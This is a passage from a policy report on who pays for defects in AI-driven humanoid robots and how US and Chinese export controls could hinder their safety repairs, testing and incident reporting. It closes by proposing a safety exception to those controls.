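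Robot suppliers will probably often answer that their own part was not faulty. In the simulated experiments where a model trained at 20 commands a second ran at five commands a second, both the model and the controller would have passed their own tests. Under a clause that requires a faulty part, the integrator would recover nothing from either supplier. If suppliers instead paid a fixed percentage of the cost, the integrator would recover some money, but a body maker would also pay for a mismatch that the integrator should have caught.

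### What research says about sharing recall costs

The rule for sharing costs can change how much testing a supplier does. Suppose a gearbox defect would cost €2 million to fix, and €100,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of the defect from 10% to 2%. The testing would save €160,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing.

| What the gearbox maker has to pay | What it saves on average by testing | Does it test? |
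|---|---|---|
| The full cost of any defect it causes | €160,000 | Yes |
| A fixed half of the cost | €80,000 | No |
| The full cost, but investigators trace only 60% of its defects to it | €96,000 | No |
| The full cost, but the buyer can collect only half the time | €80,000 | No |

Economists have studied this problem mainly with mathematical models. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* compares two contracts between a manufacturer and a supplier. Both companies can reduce failures, but neither can be sure of the other's effort. Under one contract, they investigate the root cause of only some failures. Under the other, they investigate every failure, but the supplier pays only part of the recall cost. Both contracts can lead both companies to make the most efficient effort, but selective investigation leaves more profit for the manufacturer and the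 supply chain.

That result is encouraging for robots, because tracing every failure to the model or the body would be expensive. In the same paper, a manufacturer that doesn't know how good its supplier's product is can reduce the cost of that ignorance and improve quality by offering the supplier a menu of contracts. An integrator could try something similar by offering a model maker a higher price for promising an indemnity or a lower price without one. A model maker whose own tests had gone badly would be more likely to choose the lower price.

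*Quality Implications of Warranties in a Supply Chain* finds that when a supplier and its buyer both affect quality, a penalty for failures in customers' hands leads to the best result if the supplier does not have to pay for the buyer's own defects. This is a reason to be careful with broad indemnities, because a robot integrator that could charge every accident to its suppliers would have less reason to fit a sensor that detects people.

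There is less evidence from real companies. Ni's *Supply Chain Relationship for Quality Improvement* compared how closely six carmakers' dealings with suppliers in the United States matched the incentives that economic theory recommends, over about a decade. Toyota came closest and had the lowest quality costs.

| Carmaker | Estimated quality cost compared with Toyota |
|---|---|
| Honda and Nissan | About 17% higher |
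| General Motors | 24% higher |
| Ford | About 31% higher |
| Chrysler | About 48% higher |

The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from only six companies, and Toyota differs from Chrysler in many other ways. Toyota is known for working closely with its suppliers over many years, which might improve quality regardless of the recall terms in its contracts.

*Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 large recalls and 896 pairs of American manufacturers and suppliers, and found that a recall also hurt suppliers' share prices. The damage was smaller for suppliers that had voluntarily disclosed their customers' names. Investors may therefore punish suppliers before anyone charges them for the defect, but a fall in share price doesn't show that a supplier went on to make safer parts.

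Nobody seems to have measured whether a supplier's defects fall after its contract makes it pay more for them. A researcher would need defect rates from before and after the change, both for suppliers whose contracts changed and for similar suppliers whose contracts stayed the same. Carmakers have most of that data but little reason to publish it.

### Who pays when driving software fails

Driving software is the part of a car most like a robot's AI model, and several foreign carmakers buy it from Chinese companies for cars they sell in China. Toyota, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and General Motors have chosen Momenta's software for some models there, and Audi has used Huawei's. None of these carmakers appears to have published how it would split the cost of a crash or recall with its software supplier.

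Carmakers do publish promises to their customers. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD said it would cover losses caused by its automated parking system in China. Mercedes had earlier accepted responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused while driving the car in permitted conditions. A driver can learn from these promises whom to claim from, but not whether the carmaker can recover the money from whoever wrote the code.

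China's guide for road tests allows a claim against a software developer that was at fault, but it doesn't set each party's share of the liability. Courts may also have had few chances to rule on the private contracts, because most cars on sale offer only driver assistance, which leaves responsibility mainly with the driver.

### Indemnities for robot models and bodies

Published licences for robot models, such as NVIDIA's, require the customer to indemnify the model maker, whereas in the car industry the supplier typically promises to indemnify the carmaker.

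In the earlier Leipzig example, the model maker's share of the loss was €400,000. The integrator could recover at least that much under an indemnity like those in the car industry. Under a licence like NVIDIA's, it might recover nothing and also owe the model maker's legal costs.

AI companies can offer better terms when customers demand them. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promise to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. They began in 2023, when the risk of such claims made companies nervous about using the models. These promises don't cover injuries, but model makers might start to offer injury cover if enough warehouse operators refused to buy robots without it.

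No maker of robot bodies seems to have publicly offered to cover an integrator's liability for injuries. Large customers may well have negotiated such cover privately. BMW has tested Figure's humanoids in a car plant and GXO uses Agility's in its warehouses, but the companies have not disclosed who would pay if one of the robots hurt somebody.

Even a good indemnity might not cover the largest cost of a faulty AI model. Replacing an inflator requires a new part and a mechanic, whereas a model maker can send out a corrected release for very little. Most of the cost falls on the companies that have to stop their robots and test the new release. If 2,000 robots stood idle for two weeks and each cost its user €100 a day in lost business, the total would be €2.8 million. Software licences commonly exclude such losses, so the model maker would pay none of it.

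### Suppliers shut out by trade restrictions

Takata and LG were based in countries allied with the United States, had American operations and wanted to keep selling in the American market. American prosecutors could threaten Takata with worse penalties, and General Motors could offer LG years of further orders. DTN, the alleged maker of the replacement inflators, is in China and now faces an American ban, but it had no relationship with the carmakers to lose.

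None of these cases shows what would happen if a supplier had promised an indemnity and a government then closed the market to it. Unitree might still pay an American integrator to reassure its customers in Europe, or it might decide not to spend €350,000 on a customer it could no longer supply.

An integrator can reduce its risk of bearing the cost of a supplier's defect by holding back part of the price. If it bought 20 bodies at $150,000 each and kept 10% until the robots had worked safely for two years, it would hold $300,000. That might cover most of the body maker's share of the cost of one serious injury, and the integrator wouldn't need a foreign court to collect it. The body maker would probably ask for a higher price, if it agreed at all.

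## Whether export controls block safety repairs, testing and incident reports

Holding back part of the price can help an integrator pay for an injury, but it doesn't fix the robot. Suppose the humanoid in Leipzig has crushed a worker's fingers. To prevent another accident, NVIDIA needs the log from Unitree's controller, Unitree needs to know what the model commanded, and the integrator may need a new shoulder joint from Hangzhou and a corrected model from California. The American and Chinese governments both restrict some of what their companies send abroad.

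At present, most of these exchanges are probably free. That could change quickly if either government blacklisted one of the companies.

### What American rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls. These cover goods, software and technology, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026). Items covered by the rules but not on the control list are labelled EAR99. A company can usually send an EAR99 item, such as a rubber foot pad for a robot, to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence.

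"Technology" means information needed to develop, make, operate, maintain or repair an item. It can be a drawing, a manual or something an engineer says on the phone. A guide to repairing a robot's joint counts, even if nobody could build a joint from it. Whether the guide needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. A log of joint angles usually reveals too little to count as technology, but a log that shows how a controlled part works might count.

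An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague who isn't a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Bringing Unitree's engineers to Santa Clara for a joint investigation would therefore not avoid the need for a licence. The rules also apply to American technology once it is abroad, so the integrator in Leipzig may need permission to forward NVIDIA's confidential documents to Hangzhou.

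American export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain. They also don't stop information from coming into the United States, so NVIDIA can read whatever logs Unitree sends.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other bodies that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Supplying a listed company with even the rubber foot pad may require a licence, which BIS often refuses. There is no sign that Unitree is on the list, and NVIDIA could hardly have chosen it for the reference robot if it were. Unitree is on the Pentagon's separate list of companies with alleged military ties, which doesn't itself restrict exports. But American sellers need a licence to supply many otherwise unrestricted items to military users in China, so the Pentagon listing might lead them to ask Unitree more questions.

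Suppose BIS listed a body maker whose robots were already working in Europe. The company could still send its logs to NVIDIA and download a public release of GR00T. But NVIDIA would need a licence to send the company a confidential explanation of a fault or a replacement computer.

In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended this wider rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, an integrator may have to check who owns a supplier before sending it an American fault report.

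### Can the robot's computer go to China?

Jetson Thor, the onboard computer in the reference humanoid, can, it seems, be exported to China without a licence. Arrow's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, a distributor's product page, offers the kit in several regions including China and gives its export class as 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. According to NVIDIA's compliance guide (NVIDIA, 2025), the version for cars is in a different class, 4A994.L, and has Chinese product certification. BIS controls both classes only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls don't normally require a licence for China. Waveshare's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, a retailer's page, says that NVIDIA bars sales to anyone on the Entity List and to several countries, naming Russia and Iran among them but not China.

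A rough calculation supports this. Under thresholds that BIS set in 2023, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second with 4-bit values. That figure relies on a shortcut that skips zeros, which the rule doesn't count, so the relevant speed is about half as high:

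1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The main control doesn't cover chips that score below 4,800 and aren't designed or marketed for data centres. Jetson Thor is under the limit, but a successor 16% faster would reach it. Thor has 7.5 times the AI computing power of its predecessor, so the next generation will probably exceed the limit unless BIS raises it. A Chinese laboratory might then need an American licence, or at least an exception, to replace a burnt-out computer in its robot.

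BIS tightened its chip rules on 19 November. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore, where the maker of the reference robot's hands is based. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list a new threshold among the changes, so if Jetson Thor is below the existing threshold, the rule shouldn't affect it.

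The rule also restricts the supply of chips to data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million on the same scale, or about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. Replaying one accident would take far less computing power, but the rule could affect a Chinese company that rents computers abroad to retrain a model, particularly if the data centre has other Chinese customers.

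### Model updates

The United States no longer has a special export control on AI model weights. BIS created one in January 2025 for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. The control would not have covered GR00T, since developers can download it.

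NVIDIA can publicly post a corrected GR00T for everyone, including Unitree. For private software, an exception lets a company send the original customer updates to a lawfully exported program, as long as they only correct errors and add no new abilities. Another exception allows one-for-one replacement of parts, within limits. Companies generally can't use either exception to supply a customer on the Entity List.

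### What China controls

China's rules matter most for magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and related products. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that these controls are still in force and that licences are required case by case. The controls cover dysprosium and terbium, which help the magnets in a robot's joints stay strong when hot. If an actuator maker in Ohio needs loose magnets containing these metals to repair a batch of faulty joints, its Chinese supplier must apply for a licence. A complete actuator from Hangzhou is generally a different product under the rules and probably doesn't need one.

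In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five more rare earths and processing technology, and also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A magnet made in Germany could have needed Chinese permission before it went to Texas. China suspended these controls for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months to 10 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Neither government seems to have said what will happen after that date, when the American pause on the ownership rule also ends.

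China also has blacklists. On the same day, it suspended for two more months its ban on sending dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters still have to apply for licences to supply them. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a similar extension for 11 American firms that China had barred from trading with it or making new investments there.

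China has also suspended its general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but not its ban on exports to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Some compact motor drives use gallium. China also bans exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets, but it doesn't seem to have published a control aimed at humanoid robots or their joints.

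The table shows how the rules probably apply to companies that are not on either government's blacklists.

| What the makers exchange | From the United States to China | From China to the United States or Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Accident logs | Usually free, unless they reveal controlled technology | No specific export control, but data laws may apply |
| Designs and repair instructions | Depends on the part they describe | Usually free for ordinary robot parts, but not for magnet-making technology |
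| Replacement parts | Free for Jetson Thor | Licence for some magnets; probably none for a complete joint |
| Model updates | Free if public, and usually if private | No specific control on robot models seems to exist |

A licence requirement can delay a repair even if the government eventually approves the licence. Chinese law gives the commerce ministry 45 working days, or about 63 calendar days, to decide on a dual-use licence. If 1,000 robots stood idle for all 63 days and each cost its user €100 a day, the loss would be €6.3 million. If the users kept the robots running and the unrepaired fault injured one person a month, about two more people would be hurt.

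### What happened after Huawei's listing

The best direct evidence that export controls can harm safety work comes from telecommunications. BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American companies sat on standards committees with Huawei, and explaining a technical proposal in a meeting could count as exporting technology to Huawei. BIS issued a temporary licence within a week but took more than five years to reach the current exception.

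Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020) describes the first lasting version of the rule, which covered Huawei and 114 of its affiliates. The other dates are from the notice of the current rule (BIS 2024).

| Date | What BIS did | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List | No exports to Huawei without a licence |
| 22 May 2019 | Issued a temporary licence | Work with Huawei on 5G standards, eventually until 13 August 2020 |
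| 18 June 2020 | Wrote an exception for Huawei and its affiliates | Sharing of low-level technology in recognised standards organisations |
| 9 September 2022 | Extended the exception to many other listed companies | Sharing of low-level technology and software, if the participants meant to publish the standard |
| 18 July 2024 | Removed qualifying exchanges from the export rules | The same sharing with any listed company, including work on standards already published |

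BIS wrote that American companies "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", partly because listed companies other than Huawei were present and the early exceptions didn't cover them. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet. The 2022 version of the exception still left out more than 400 organisations that BIS had by then listed under other provisions.

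Some of the comments BIS received were about safety. One organisation said the limits deprived it of timely information about cyberattacks and software weaknesses. Another warned that listed companies might not share the weaknesses they found if they were excluded. A third expected its lawyers to forbid it from attending any meeting where a listed company might be present.

BIS's account is good evidence that companies may stop talking because their lawyers can't be sure the law allows the conversation, even when it probably does. BIS runs these controls and had little reason to exaggerate the damage they did. However, it didn't say how many companies had withdrawn, and the commenters wanted looser rules.

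### Would the standards exception cover a robot accident?

The exception for standards work mostly wouldn't cover investigating and repairing an unsafe robot. Suppose BIS listed a Chinese body maker, and NVIDIA wanted to work with it to find out why a robot's hand came down 10 centimetres from a crate. The exception covers technology and software that is EAR99 or that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, along with some encryption. Much of what the two companies would discuss probably falls into those categories. But the exchange must also be for a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish, so a confidential investigation to find the cause and repair the robot wouldn't qualify.

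The exception is more likely to cover testing. BIS said that checking products against a published standard can qualify, and that a certification body can take part even if it didn't help write the standard. So the companies could probably share ordinary technical data to test the robot against ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard. If the robot failed, the exception might not cover a discussion of how to redesign its arm, and it doesn't cover spare parts.

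The companies could present their findings as material for the draft standard on balancing robots. That might work for general lessons, such as how a robot should fall after an emergency stop, but a cautious lawyer would probably not let an engineer discuss one company's faulty shoulder sensor on that basis.

### The case for the controls

The American government justifies its export controls mainly on military grounds. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons and other sensitive technology, and that China wants such models so it can surpass American military power. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same computing power in other countries.

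These arguments have some force for robots. Software that keeps a humanoid upright while it lifts a crate could also help it carry ammunition, and a detailed report on why a robot fell can help a rival build a more stable one.

China's stated reasons are similar. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability. But China has suspended and extended them in step with trade talks, which suggests they are also useful for bargaining.

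The companies that commented on the standards rule replied that silence carries security risks too. BIS came to agree, concluding that losing American influence over standards was a far greater threat than letting blacklisted companies see some low-level technology. That reasoning only partly supports sharing accident reports, because BIS made its exception largely to protect American leadership, and helping a blacklisted Chinese company repair its robots would not obviously do that.

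There seems to be no public case of an export control blocking a humanoid's repair, a safety test or an accident report. Elon Musk's complaint about magnet shortages was about producing Tesla's Optimus robot, not repairing it. The claim that controls will delay urgent repairs or hide dangerous faults is therefore still a prediction, though the Huawei case makes it a reasonable one. The lack of examples is only weak evidence against it, because humanoids are new and governments usually keep licence applications confidential.

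### What a safety exception would have to permit

Nobody seems to have proposed a detailed export exception for robot accidents. On the day the FCC banned imports of new foreign robots, it issued a waiver allowing safety updates, but that waiver doesn't authorise exports.

Aviation offers a better model. American export rules for Russia generally call for refusing licences, but officials consider flight-safety requests case by case. An international convention also lets the country that made an aircraft join the investigation of a crash abroad. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022, American investigators travelled there to help, and a laboratory in Washington worked on the cockpit voice recorder. The two countries cooperated despite their rivalry, but this depended on the convention and on national investigators, and humanoid robots have no equivalent convention.

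A robot exception would have to apply to companies on the Entity List, since other companies can already exchange most of what they need. It could take effect when a robot injures or nearly injures someone, or turns out to have a dangerous defect. The table shows what the exception might allow and what might stay restricted.

| The exception would permit | Governments could still control |
|---|---|
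| Logs, fault reports and test results for the type of robot involved | Records from military robots |
| Instructions for inspecting and repairing the faulty part | Instructions for manufacturing it |
| Replacement parts of the same performance for robots already sold | Stronger joints or faster computers |
| Updates that remove the danger | Updates that mainly add new abilities |

Updates would cause the most argument. If NVIDIA trains a model to detect hands better in dim light, it will probably detect everything else better too. A regulator could allow the update if it was meant to fix a reported danger and NVIDIA had tested that it did. If releasing the update seemed too risky, the makers could send a simpler fix, such as a lower speed limit in dim light, until they had a licence for the full update.

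The exception should let companies act at once and report to the government afterwards, because waiting for a licence would defeat much of its purpose. It should also let independent laboratories and safety authorities receive the same information as the makers. Its wording must be clear enough for a company lawyer to approve an exchange the same day. After BIS created an exception for standards in 2020, it took four years to fix the uncertainty that deterred companies.

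China would need a matching rule, because an American exception wouldn't lift Chinese restrictions on exporting magnets or logs stored on Chinese servers. It could grant a standing licence for magnets used in safety repairs and quick approval for sending accident data abroad. Its suspended October 2025 controls provide a precedent, since they waived the licence requirement for humanitarian exports such as emergency medical supplies and disaster relief.

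Until then, American companies can avoid most of the problem by publishing what they know. If NVIDIA posted a fault report and a corrected model on its website, even a blacklisted body maker could use them. But hackers could learn about weaknesses from what is published, and lawyers could use it as evidence against the company, so few companies are likely to publish full details unless a law requires it.
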